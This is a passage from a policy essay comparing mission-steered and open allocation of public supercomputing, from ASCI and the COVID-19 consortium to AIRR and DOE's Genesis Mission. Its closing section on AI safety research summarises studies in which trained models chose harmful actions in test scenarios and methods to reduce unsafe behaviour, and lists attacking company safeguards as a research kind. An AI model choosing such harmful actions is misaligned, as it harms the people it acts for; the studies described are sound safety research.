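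Fugaku's most useful early work, on COVID-19, was unplanned. RIKEN opened part of the machine to research on the disease in April 2020, almost a year before full service. Makoto Tsubokura's team simulated how droplets from coughing and speech travel through trains, offices and concert halls with different masks, partitions and ventilation. Officials needed advice on these measures immediately, and the simulations informed it. Another team, under Yasushi Okuno, screened 2,128 existing drugs for signs that they might block a viral protein. Two of its better-known candidates, niclosamide and nitazoxanide, went into clinical trials around the world, but neither became a standard treatment.

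### The COVID-19 consortium

The United States organised its own emergency computing on a larger scale. In March 2020 the White House, DOE, the National Science Foundation and IBM created the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium within a week, as Brase, Campbell and colleagues recounted in *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022). It grew to 43 members, including national laboratories, universities and cloud companies, with a combined capacity of about 600 quadrillion operations a second. Members offered whatever time they could spare, so the consortium had no fixed share of any machine and no central budget for computing.

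Researchers applied to the consortium by sending one short proposal to a common website. Experts checked whether each proposal was sound, urgent and in need of a large computer, and a second group matched it with a suitable machine. They tried to do this in days, while the ordinary route to a large American machine takes months and applicants usually have to choose the machine first. The consortium clearly succeeded in making access faster and simpler, and it supported more than 100 projects.

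The medical results were modest. Many projects searched for molecules that might attach to the virus, but none produced a drug that changed the course of the pandemic. Some projects had more immediate aims. A group at Duke University simulated how two patients could safely share one ventilator, but the feared shortage eased and few hospitals had to try it. In November 2020 the consortium began asking for work that could help patients within about six months, which suggests that its leaders thought the earlier projects were too far removed from treatment.

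The consortium gave computing access to people who had no connection to a laboratory with its own machines, and it let researchers use machines that belonged to different owners. A laboratory with its own discretionary time could evidently act even faster. Researchers at Oak Ridge used Summit to screen about 8,000 compounds in February 2020, a month before the consortium existed. Some consortium projects would probably have found a machine anyway, because DOE was also awarding time on Summit through ALCC.

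The mission can also be compared with the work that did save lives. American government scientists and the company Moderna settled the design of their vaccine in January 2020, thanks to years of earlier research on related viruses. In June, the British RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial needed thousands of patients and a simple protocol. A lack of computing power did not hold up the search for treatments in 2020, so a mission that supplied more of it could help only to a limited extent.

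### Rewriting software for exascale machines

The sponsors of DOE's Exascale Computing Project, by contrast, worried from the beginning that fast machines would arrive before anyone could use them. An exascale computer can do at least a million trillion operations a second. From 2016 to 2024 the project spent about $1.8 billion, mainly on people who rewrote scientific programs and the software they depend on. The three machines, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, were funded separately and together cost about as much. The project had no large permanent share of machine time, but its teams could use Frontier before most other scientists.

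The project defined success in advance for 11 of its scientific programs. Each had a "figure of merit", which measured how much useful work it did per second, such as the number of particles it moved forward in time. The goal was

new figure of merit ÷ 2016 figure of merit ≥ 50.

The older machines could do about 20,000 trillion operations a second, and an exascale machine is 50 times as fast. A program that just met the goal of a 50-fold speedup had therefore only matched the gain in hardware, and any further speedup came largely from better methods and code. Most of the programs passed. WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, ran about 500 times as fast as its predecessor, so better software contributed very roughly a factor of ten.

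This is better evidence than a list of achievements, because the managers set the baseline before the work began and reported programs that fell short. However, it measures only speed. A plasma simulation that runs 500 times as fast may lead to a better accelerator, but the project ended too early to show whether it would.

Without the mission, exascale computers would probably still have been built in some form, since China reportedly had two running in 2021. But most of the new scientific software would probably have arrived late, and some of it not at all. Chip companies pay for programs that run AI models or graphics and have much less interest in plasma physics, while university groups can seldom spare three years to rewrite a program that already works.

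The project's results also spread well beyond its chosen programs. Its libraries are free to use, so an astrophysicist who applies to INCITE can build on software that DOE paid for as part of a mission. In this way, mission funding helps open competition. The weak point is maintenance, because software needs constant repair and the project's funding ended in 2024. DOE has supported smaller groups to maintain the most important pieces.

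### Evidence from wartime research contracts

None of these programmes had a proper comparison group. The closest thing to one comes from outside computing. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent more than half a billion dollars, an enormous sum at the time, on over 2,000 contracts for radar, explosives, medicines and other military needs. Its director, Vannevar Bush, later argued for nearly the opposite approach, letting scientists choose their own problems. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced what followed from the OSRD's spending in *America, Jump-Started* (2023).

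Gross and Sampat collected records of the office's contracts and the inventions that came from them. They then looked at pairs of a place and a technology, such as electronics in one county of Massachusetts, and compared pairs in which OSRD had paid for many wartime inventions with pairs in which it had paid for few. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time:

effect = (change in patents where OSRD was active) − (change in patents elsewhere).

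After the Second World War, patenting pulled ahead in the pairs of place and technology that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had funded heavily, and it stayed ahead until at least 1970. Places that always patented more than others do not distort this result, but places that would have grown faster without the funding do. The heavily funded places also gained more high-technology firms and jobs, and American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies that OSRD had supported.

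The study is good evidence that a large mission can change what a country invents for decades, but weaker evidence that the country invents more, because inventors may have moved from unfunded places to funded ones. If patents rise from 100 to 160 in a funded place and from 100 to 120 in an unfunded one, the estimated effect is 40. But if ten of the 160 came from inventors who would otherwise have produced them in the unfunded place, the totals without the move would have been 150 and 130, and the effect would be 20. Many of the funded places also won military contracts during the Cold War, so OSRD may not have caused all of their growth in the 1960s.

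OSRD also had advantages that a peacetime computing programme lacks. It paid for staff, equipment and materials, often supported several approaches to one problem, and had armed forces that wanted the results immediately. The federal government had paid for very little university research before the war, so OSRD had plenty of talent to put to work. Another 8 million GPU-hours will not have that kind of effect in a country that already funds research heavily.

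### The first evaluation of AIRR

Britain commissioned an evaluation of its programme early on. In February 2025 the government hired the consultants London Economics for about £265,000, or 0.1% of the £250 million it was spending on AIRR's first two machines, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Their job was to find out whether better access to compute had led to more science, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The contract ran until the end of March 2026, and the government published the results in November.

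The consultants examined how the government had set up Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, and surveyed the people who used them. Salmon reported that researchers at 43 British universities had run 414 projects. The vast majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources spent getting access. Around two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The consultants also found that the staff who ran the machines had become more skilled and that universities and companies were cooperating more.

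Isambard-AI went from announcement to full service in under two years, a speed that has been called "remarkable". The evidence for this is strong because the dates are on record. Speed mattered because supercomputers fall quickly in the world ranking of the most powerful machines. In November 2025 Isambard-AI ranked 11th and Dawn 92nd. A year later they ranked 15th and 117th.

The two-fifths figure is much harder to interpret, because a user who answers that AIRR "led to" a new product is estimating what would have happened without AIRR, and may have little idea. A group with a good plan might have rented chips, borrowed a university cluster or done the work on a smaller scale. If three in ten users would have produced something new without AIRR, the gain from AIRR is one in ten users, not four in ten. Operators still need user surveys to learn what people used a machine for, how they rate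 the service, where they got stuck and what they believe it did for them.

Surveys also miss users who do not reply. Suppose half of all users reply and 40% of those report an innovation. The true share among all users could be anything from 20%, if none of the non-respondents had one, to 70%, if they all did. Grateful users are probably more likely to reply, particularly if they hope to apply again. The phrase "innovations, products or services" is also broad, and might cover both a new medical test and a slightly better piece of code.

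The government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to think early about a clear baseline and covers experimental methods. AIRR's evaluators started work after Dawn had begun running projects, so they could not observe every user before access began. UKRI could get a better comparison by spending a few years following the winners and losers of its occasional lotteries, which would cost little and reveal more than another survey.

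A survey of users is an especially poor way to judge whether AIRR has led to safer AI. Safety research benefits people who have never used the machine, and its best result may be that a company fixes a fault before release.

The finding that AIRR met demand in its first phase suggests that it made little difference who had priority. The themed AI for Science call opened only in late November 2025, four months before the contract ended. The evaluation therefore shows what users made of a new and fairly uncrowded public machine, but it cannot show whether mission steering works better than open competition, because there had been hardly any steering to evaluate.

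This also seems to conflict with the official reason for the programme. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, government guidance updated in June 2026, describes an "acute under-provision" of public compute. Both can be true if people who needed compute did not know about AIRR or could not use it. In that case, the early shortage was partly a lack of skills and publicity.

### Six pounds for every pound

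The government's companion report on the economic returns of Britain's AI compute investments gives a central estimate of £6 for every £1 of public spending. The figure covers these investments broadly, so it is not an estimate of the return on AIRR alone.

A ratio like this depends on how much of the benefit the spending caused. If half the benefits the analysts counted would have come anyway, £6 falls to £3. If five-sixths would have come anyway, the public only gets its money back. Benefits from computing are also spread over many years, and some of the largest, such as a new drug, are rare and hard to predict, so even a careful and fair central estimate can be far from the truth.

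The £6 return, if accurate, would be a reason to spend money on compute rather than leave it unspent, but it would not show which way of allocating computing time is better. To make a case for missions, analysts would need to compare the returns on awards steered towards missions with the returns on open awards.

Salmon reported that Technopolis, working for the government, also put current British demand for computing at 33 billion to 40 billion hours a year on H100 chips and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes met around 15% of current demand. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply if it ran without stopping. The 15% may describe the habits of the people surveyed more than hours of use, and Technopolis warned that its survey probably overrepresented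 users of national facilities. Officials should find out which base each number refers to before using either to plan a £750 million machine.

### Why some missions did better

The successful programmes have a few things in common, and most of them concern what surrounded the computer.

| Programme | Goal | Compute directed to it | Cost | Who had to use the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI | Three-dimensional weapons simulation on a 100-trillion machine | Whole machines, apart from some university use | Over $5.2 billion in ten years | Laboratory directors, every year |
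| K computer's strategic fields | Progress in five broad fields | About half of one machine | About ¥110 billion for the machine | Varied by field |
| COVID-19 consortium | Faster research on the virus | Whatever members offered | No central computing budget | Nobody in particular |
| Exascale Computing Project | Selected programs at least 50 times as fast | Early use of new machines | About $1.8 billion, excluding machines | DOE's laboratories and computing centres |

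ASCI and the exascale project both had goals that outsiders could test, so it was possible to say later whether they had delivered. GAO's audit shows that this did not make them well managed. Both spent most of their money on people and software, and both had somebody committed to using the result. ASCI's laboratory directors had to sign an assessment every year, and in the exascale project DOE was about to own three machines that its scientists could not yet use properly.

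The COVID-19 consortium had the weakest results of the four, despite its speed, goodwill and a great deal of computing power. It had no common target at first and paid for no staff of its own. Nobody had promised to test the molecules its researchers proposed, and laboratories and hospitals were overwhelmed and had many other candidates to try.

This explanation is uncertain, because most potential drugs fail whoever finds them, and the consortium's searches might have failed even with better organisation and a large budget. Fugaku allows a partial check, because its droplet and drug projects ran on the same machine during the same emergency. The droplet team could compare its simulations with quick airflow experiments, and officials were waiting to use the advice. Okuno's drug candidates needed long trials, which somebody else had to run. The droplet work had much more influence, but it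 also tackled an easier problem, and nobody has measured how many infections it prevented.

Looking for what successful missions had in common can also mislead, because some failed missions, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, shared some of the same features. Between 1982 and the early 1990s the Japanese government spent more than ¥50 billion on computers that would reason with logic. The project had a ten-year plan, plenty of money and many able engineers, and it built working machines. But few people ever used them, because businesses preferred ordinary computers, which were getting faster and cheaper every year. A testable goal and money for staff were not enough without a customer. ASCI avoided this problem partly by building its machines from commercial chips, so it benefited from the same progress that made the Fifth Generation machines uncompetitive.

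AIRR's mission calls come with no targets or money for salaries, and they don't require anyone to use what a project produces. UKRI could cheaply add a requirement of this last kind by asking applicants to name a hospital, company or public body that has agreed to try the result. This would suit a model for eye disease very well but research on new algorithms badly, because the eventual users of an algorithm may not know yet that they need it.

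## Whether missions displace other research

A mission can deliver useful results and still be a net loss if it displaces work that would have been more valuable. It can displace work by taking machine time, money or researchers' attention, and measuring each kind of loss requires different data.

A mission displaces machine time when it takes hours that another project would have used. An evaluator would need to know how many hours each kind of project used before and after the mission began, how much of the machine stood idle, and how reviewers rated the projects that were denied time. A mission displaces money when a government pays for it by shrinking other grants. An office's total budget can hold steady while officials move money around inside it, so an evaluator would learn more from the number and size of ordinary grants than from the total. A mission can also displace researchers'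 attention, which is the hardest of the three to observe. A physicist who spends the spring on a mission proposal has less time for research, and may give up an earlier line of work if the proposal wins. An evaluator would have to compare the publications of both winning and losing applicants before and after the call for proposals.

### A machine with 100 units of time

Suppose a government moves 20 of a machine's 100 units of time to a mission. Let M be the units the mission gets, I the units that used to stand idle, and W the units that the mission's projects would have won in open competition anyway. Other projects then lose

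L = M − I − W,

or nothing if the result is below zero.

| Situation | M | I | W | Units other projects lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full machine, and no mission project would have won | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Machine with 15 idle units | 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Full machine, and mission projects would have won 12 units | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Full machine, and mission projects would have won all 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

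An operator that gives up 20 units can lose less than a fifth of the science by dropping the weakest projects first. If the average project produces 1 point of value per unit and the weakest 20 units produce 0.6 each, the loss is 12 points, and the mission has to produce more than that for a net gain. But reviewers seem to be poor at ranking strong proposals. If they cannot tell which projects are weakest, they will drop projects closer to the average, and the loss will be closer to 20 points.

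In the last row nobody loses anything, but the mission also hasn't changed what the machine does. On a full machine, every extra hour that a mission gives its projects is an hour that others lose. A sponsor therefore can't claim both that a mission gave its field a lot of extra time on a full machine and that it displaced nothing.

A machine can change rows, as AIRR did when it went from having spare capacity in its first phase to being under strain later. Frontier and Aurora belong in the full-machine rows because INCITE applicants request about twice the hours available.

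### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), named six priority domains: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges and 90 days to identify the federal computing "available to support the Mission". The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood took this to mean that the government was redirecting existing investment and, by implication, putting less emphasis on all basic science.

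The order committed no funding, which supports the first part of that reading. The second part was too strong, because the 26 challenges DOE published in February 2026 include some very basic science. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* lists "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" alongside the power grid, nuclear clean-up and data centres. Some challenges also have numerical targets, which AIRR's priority areas lack. For the grid, DOE wants decisions made 20 to 100 times as fast, and cost and reliability improved by up to 10%.

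The Genesis Mission still includes basic science, provided it can use AI. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that a suitable problem has "good data scaling laws" (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). He meant that a model of the problem keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. Gil acknowledged that some problems lack the data or need methods that do not exist yet. The mission therefore selects research by technique as well as by subject, much as INCITE selects it by scale, and theorists in fields that produce little data may be unable to take part.

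In March, the Department of Energy (DOE) invited proposals for two sizes of project. Phase one offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show that AI gave them a real advantage in one piece of research. Phase two offered larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. On 22 July, DOE announced 278 awards. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) breaks them down by lead institution.

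| Lead institution | Awards | Share of awards |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 4 | 1% |

The 278 awards totaled about $250 million, out of the $293 million that DOE had set aside, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). DOE's announcement gave no total, as ANS's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* pointed out. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the $5 billion in the same day's headlines as commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, which are also contributing data sets and research facilities.

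One nuclear energy project received $60 million of that, four times the maximum DOE had advertised for phase two. The other 277 awards average about $690,000, which is consistent with FedScoop's report that most winners were small phase-one teams. Dividing $5 billion among the 278 projects would give an average of $18 million and lead people to expect far too much of them.

The White House also widened the Genesis Mission. It now has 33 challenges, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The White House's list includes childhood cancer and the analysis of decades of space data.

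### How Genesis projects get computing time

Genesis teams access computing through the American Science Cloud, a shared platform that connects AI models, scientific data and the computers of DOE's laboratories. Much of the hardware already existed, including the machines at NERSC, Oak Ridge and Argonne to which users can submit jobs through the platform (Childers, 2026, *Intro to AmSC for HEP*). INCITE and ALCC also allocate time on machines at these centres.

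A team needs a Genesis award before it can request computing resources. Under the rules in the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*, the project leader then fills in a questionnaire about the resources the team will need and waits for approval. The resources belong to the project, so a scientist who leaves it loses access. Reviewers judge the research once, when DOE makes the award, and officials decide on the computing afterwards. An INCITE panel, by contrast, compares each request for computing hours with competing requests.

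So far only approved phase-one teams can use the platform, and they get the Model Access Gateway, a service for using AI models and building automated workflows with them. Childers described the gateway as backed by industry models. A team that mostly sends questions to a commercial model needs little time on Frontier, so the first 278 projects may have displaced few node-hours. That could change, because DOE has promised the winners high-performance computing at its laboratories, and phase-two teams will probably want more of it.

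The competitive pools do not seem to have shrunk. ALCC's estimates for Frontier and Aurora for the year from July 2026 matched those for the previous year in the Department of Energy's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)*. This is weak evidence because ALCC was already inviting proposals on 21 November 2025, three days before Trump signed the order, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). INCITE had also chosen its 2026 projects from proposals that predated the mission.

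Missions can also displace other research when the total number of hours on offer stays the same. ALCC favours administration priorities, so officials could fill much of it with Genesis projects, and centre directors could do the same with their discretionary time. There is no sign yet that Genesis has taken hours from open competition, but the rounds that could show this are the 2027 ones. DOE could show whether it has happened by publishing how many node-hours Genesis projects used under each route. The executive order requires an annual report on the platform's users, research outcomes and partnerships, but it doesn't require an account of what other research lost.

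Some of the mission's computing replaces very similar computing. SYNAPS-I, a project that DOE listed as already under way, uses AI to analyse images from X-ray and neutron facilities. Its scientists now start their image reconstructions through the platform's job scheduler. They told Lee that they "were able to do this all before", though the shared tools make the system easier to maintain. In the example of the 100-unit machine, such hours count towards W. Counting all the hours that pass through the platform would therefore overstate what the mission took from others.

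New machines could serve chosen missions without taking hours from existing users, such as astrophysicists on Frontier. Gil called the gap between what researchers could use and what the laboratories had "massive", and DOE plans three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at Oak Ridge and Argonne. It requested $1.2 billion for 2027 to support them and some quantum computing work. According to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), the money would come from funds that Congress had already approved for hydrogen energy hubs, so hydrogen developers would bear the cost.

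### Who pays for the mission

Critics worry more about research grants than about computing hours. The president asked Congress for deep cuts to DOE's Office of Science two years in a row, and computing fared better than most other fields in both requests. The table combines figures from the office's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* and from Zhang. Each column compares the request with what Congress provided the year before.

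| Programme | 2026 request | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | −2% | −1% |
| Fusion energy | −6% | −6% |
| Nuclear physics | −7% | −9% |
| High energy physics | −9% | −9% |
| Basic energy sciences | −13% | −20% |
| Biological and environmental research | −55% | −54% |
| Whole Office of Science | −14% | −13% |

Congress rejected the cuts proposed for 2026, so they were not actual losses. It gave the office $8.4 billion, an increase of 1.9%, and raised funding for advanced computing by 7.7%, more than for any other programme, according to Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*. For 2027, the House bill would give advanced computing $1.18 billion, compared with the president's request of $1.10 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Congress had not settled the 2027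 budget by early December 2026.

The stronger version of the charge is that money is being moved within the total. According to a coalition statement published by the Association of American Universities (AAU), funding for the office's fundamental research fell by $200 million, or 5%, over three years. The 2027 request would cut another $890 million, or 34%, from its major research programmes, sparing only fusion. These figures imply a base of about $2.6 billion. The $293 million Genesis call equals about 11% of that base but only 3.5% of the office's whole budget, much of which goes on running large facilities. Other parts of DOE took part in the call and may have paid for some of it, but the comparison helps explain why a fairly small programme alarms people who depend on grants.

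Physicists were particularly uneasy after DOE said in March that it would merge its programmes for nuclear and high energy physics. In *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026), Adrian Cho reported that every physicist who spoke to *Science* expected a funding squeeze to help pay for Genesis. Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago said the department was merging the programmes because it had lost too many staff to run both. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists both programmes among the sponsors of the call, so physicists could win some of the money back.

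Some of the mission's money was new rather than taken from existing science. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the July 2025 budget law added $150 million for AI models at DOE, which funded part of a $320 million round of awards that December. Many critics support the mission itself. AAU counts it among the areas that need more federal investment. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, called the $293 million "a good thing to do" but objected that President Trump also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 55% (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

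In its 2027 request, DOE openly says that the "consolidation of several core research efforts" in mathematics and computing allows more spending on supercomputers, quantum science and AI. Gil gave the reason for this trade in testimony to the House science committee, where he argued that AI could make some research 100 or even 10,000 times as fast and that a rival country that achieved this first would gain an unacceptable lead. The mission's formal goal is more modest, to double the productivity of American research in ten years.

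If research funding falls by 34%, each remaining dollar has to produce about 1.5 times as much (1 ÷ 0.66) to keep output level. Meeting the goal of doubling productivity would more than cover that, but the cut would arrive in one year and the gain over ten. The gain would also go mostly to fields with the right kind of data, while the request would cut nearly every field. DOE's argument is strongest for subjects such as materials science, where laboratories can generate data quickly. It is much weaker for atmospheric science, which would lose monitoring stations under the same request.

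New projects did displace other research at the National Science Foundation. The foundation's 2026 budget was only 3% lower than the year before, but it planned to make 46% fewer grants than its average for 2021 to 2024, according to a report in *Nature* cited by the American Institute of Physics. The main reason was that the White House was holding back $1 billion for Grand Research Challenges. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* (Eos, 2026) reports that the foundation was also expanding X-Labs, a new programme with no funding of its own in the 2026 budget. Neither is a computing mission, but the foundation's total budget barely reflected the change, and the same could happen at DOE.

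### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

A government can redirect money and machines in a single budget, but scientists are harder to redirect because they have trained for years in one subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the Harvard economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how much it costs to get them to change subjects. He studied NIH, which funds medical research through open competitions and through themed calls with separate budgets. NIH staff told him that they used these calls partly to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants.

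Myers needed a measure of how far a call was from a scientist's usual work. He took an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It scores two documents, a and b, by adding up the topics they share:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b).

The weight w(j, a) is large when document a mentions topic j often and few other documents mention it. Two texts about the Zika virus therefore score as more similar than two texts about cells. Myers compared scientists' past papers with the stated aims of each call, then looked at who applied.

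He assumed that each scientist weighs the likely reward against the effort of applying, which grows as the subject becomes less familiar. He also accounted for competition, since a call offering more money attracts more applicants. The model then gives the extra funding needed to make up for a given distance from a scientist's past work.

Getting a scientist to shift research by one standard deviation of similarity took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of Myers's working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small shift; *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019) compares a change of roughly this kind to switching from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, tested in the same animal. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect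 of being at the 80th percentile of similarity, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

It is less clear whether themed calls are worth their extra cost. In the working paper, Myers found that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. The published version is slightly more favorable to themed calls, because they seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. But those scientists would presumably have done good work on open grants too, so some of the mission's gain is a loss to other fields. According to Dinerstein's summary of the working paper, many scientists also went back to their main interests when the award ended.

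These estimates come from medical research between 2002 and 2009, and moving scientists towards AI may cost less. Many already want to use it, and a biologist can add a machine-learning model to a familiar problem without changing subject. NIH's themed calls, by contrast, often covered topics that researchers had neglected.

### Themed calls and old work under new names

By Myers's figures, the Genesis call should not have drawn many scientists far from their existing research. If paying four times as much costs an extra $1 million, the starting amount is about $330,000 a year. A phase-one award is worth two to three times that at an annual rate, but a whole team shares it and it ends after nine months. Yet DOE received more than 5,000 applications and selected fewer than 6% of them, according to Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*.

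Gil took the response as proof that scientists were "ready to reimagine how discovery happens". That may be true of many applicants, but some had probably been doing similar work already, and others may have had nowhere else to apply. Researchers compare a themed call with their alternatives, so a government can move them to a mission by cutting ordinary grants, without offering them more money. In that case, a large number of applications partly reflects how scarce other funding has become.

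If each application took two weeks of one person's work, applicants also spent roughly 200 working years in total, more than nine-tenths of it on proposals that lost. Some of that work will be useful elsewhere. Open competitions waste applicants' time too, but INCITE, an open competition, accepted nearly half of its new proposals for 2026.

The easiest way to respond to a themed call is to describe existing work in new words, and governments do this as well as scientists. The $320 million of Genesis awards in December 2025 seemed to mix new projects with ones DOE had already planned, and some of the competitions had opened in 2024, a year before the mission existed. DOE published its list of challenges on which work had "already started" only a few months after the order.

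Relabelling does little harm to other fields, because the same people carry on with the same research. But it makes a mission look more productive than it is, since the sponsor can claim results that were coming anyway. It is also unfair to researchers who describe their work plainly and lose to people who are better at fitting theirs to a theme. Funders could check for relabelling with Myers's method, by scoring how similar each winning proposal is to its applicants' earlier papers. A very high score would not prove relabelling, since experts ought to work on what they know. But if nearly all the winners scored that high, the mission would have redirected very little research.

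A call that offers only computing time, as AIRR's do, will probably redirect even fewer researchers, since it mostly suits teams that already have funding for work near the theme. It can still take machine time away from other research. A linguist whose project fits none of the six priority areas loses access to the machine even if no fusion researcher has changed direction.

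## What steering does to access for AI safety research

AI safety researchers are in much the same position as that linguist, because none of the six priority areas in AIRR's 2026 call mentions their subject. But they have two routes to access that the linguist lacks. They can describe their work as "AI for scientific discovery", and ministers have guaranteed AISI its own computing time. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) once put safe and trustworthy AI first in a national call, then made it one aim among several.

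How much these choices matter depends on the research. Some safety projects need hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, while others need very few but require a company's permission to study its models.

### Which safety research needs a large machine

Researchers need the most compute when they train models themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so many descriptions of AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varied only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations, each with a safe action and a harmful one to choose between. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding text in which AI behaved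 well, about 1% of the total, cut this to 9%. The experiment required control of the training data from the start, so nobody could have run it on a finished model.

Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, twice what an AIRR entry award provides. They did not have enough computing power to repeat the runs, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Training each of their four main versions five times would take about 400,000 GPU-hours.

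In the same experiments, most of the benefit remained when the team added the good examples only in the last 9% of training, so other teams may be able to save compute by running only that stage. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, that stage takes about 1,800 GPU-hours, and an entry award would cover five attempts. A team would still need to start from a model that someone else had partly trained.

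O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, started from an open Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. They trained it on 600 million more tokens, half of which taught it that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a specially marked context. This reduced bad behaviour outside that context, although a simpler method worked at least as well. The results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights. A team with enough compute for only one size could easily have missed this and trusted the method at sizes where it may not work.

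Interpretability projects vary widely in how much computing they need. *MoRFI* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into simpler features, to three language models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) explores ways to transfer findings about one model's internal workings to another. If this works well, researchers could study a small model closely and avoid much of the computing needed to analyse a large one.

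Testing a model with short questions takes little compute. Testing an AI agent on a long task takes more, and the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits on an agent's compute changes its measured capability. A test that uses little compute can therefore understate a danger. But when a company owns the model and runs it on its own computers, testers need credits to pay for using it, and hours on Isambard-AI are of little help.

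| Kind of research | Computing needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training small models from scratch | About 20,000 GPU-hours per run in Tice and colleagues' experiments | Training data and software |
| Further training of an open model | Depends on the model's size and the amount of text | Open weights |
| Interpretability | Modest for one small model, large for many big ones | Weights |
| Testing AI agents | Grows with the length of the task | Weights, or an API and credits |
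| Attacking a company's safeguards | Often modest | Often the company's cooperation |

### The NAIRR pilot's safety-first call

The United States came closest to making safety a computing mission in the first call of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. Under a 2020 law, NSF and the White House led a task force to plan the resource. The task force's final report, in January 2023, suggested starting with a pilot. That October, President Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI gave NSF 90 days to launch one, according to Bates in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NSF launched it in January 2024 with 12 other federal agencies and more than 25 partners outside government.

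The pilot's first call took its theme from the order. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions to applicants listed five kinds of research:

- testing and evaluating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models more interpretable and private
- defending models against attacks
- ensuring that models respect society's values and safety guarantees

Fit with the theme was the first criterion listed, though projects in fields such as health care, the environment and education could "secondarily be considered". Applications were limited to three pages, projects had to finish within six months, and all results had to be publishable. The publication requirement suits most interpretability research but could exclude a study of how to make a model help with a biological attack.

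On 6 May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy (DOE) announced 35 awards of computing access. NSF-funded machines hosted 27 projects and DOE systems hosted eight, according to DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Some teams planned to study the safety and security of language models, while others planned to map damage to permafrost, identify farm pests or build a model for aquatic science. Stanford's winning teams worked on robotics and hospital computer vision, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024).

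FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that about 50 projects received positive reviews, so roughly 15 of them missed out. The chosen projects included work on permafrost and farm pests. It is unclear whether any of the 15 were about AI safety. The pilot had to match each project to a particular system, so some may have missed out because the system they needed was already full.

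NSF opened the next call on the day it announced the awards. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, this call was for projects "related to advancing AI research", with monthly reviews and 12-month awards. It also offered resources from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By autumn 2024 the pilot had made more than 150 awards, in subjects from cybersecurity to wildfire detection.

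A later version of the call, reproduced by the funding site Granted AI, has six focus areas. The first combines methods for scientific discovery with work to improve "AI interpretability, security and trust". The others include automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and workforce training. The call still covers safety research, but it also covers most other uses of AI in science.

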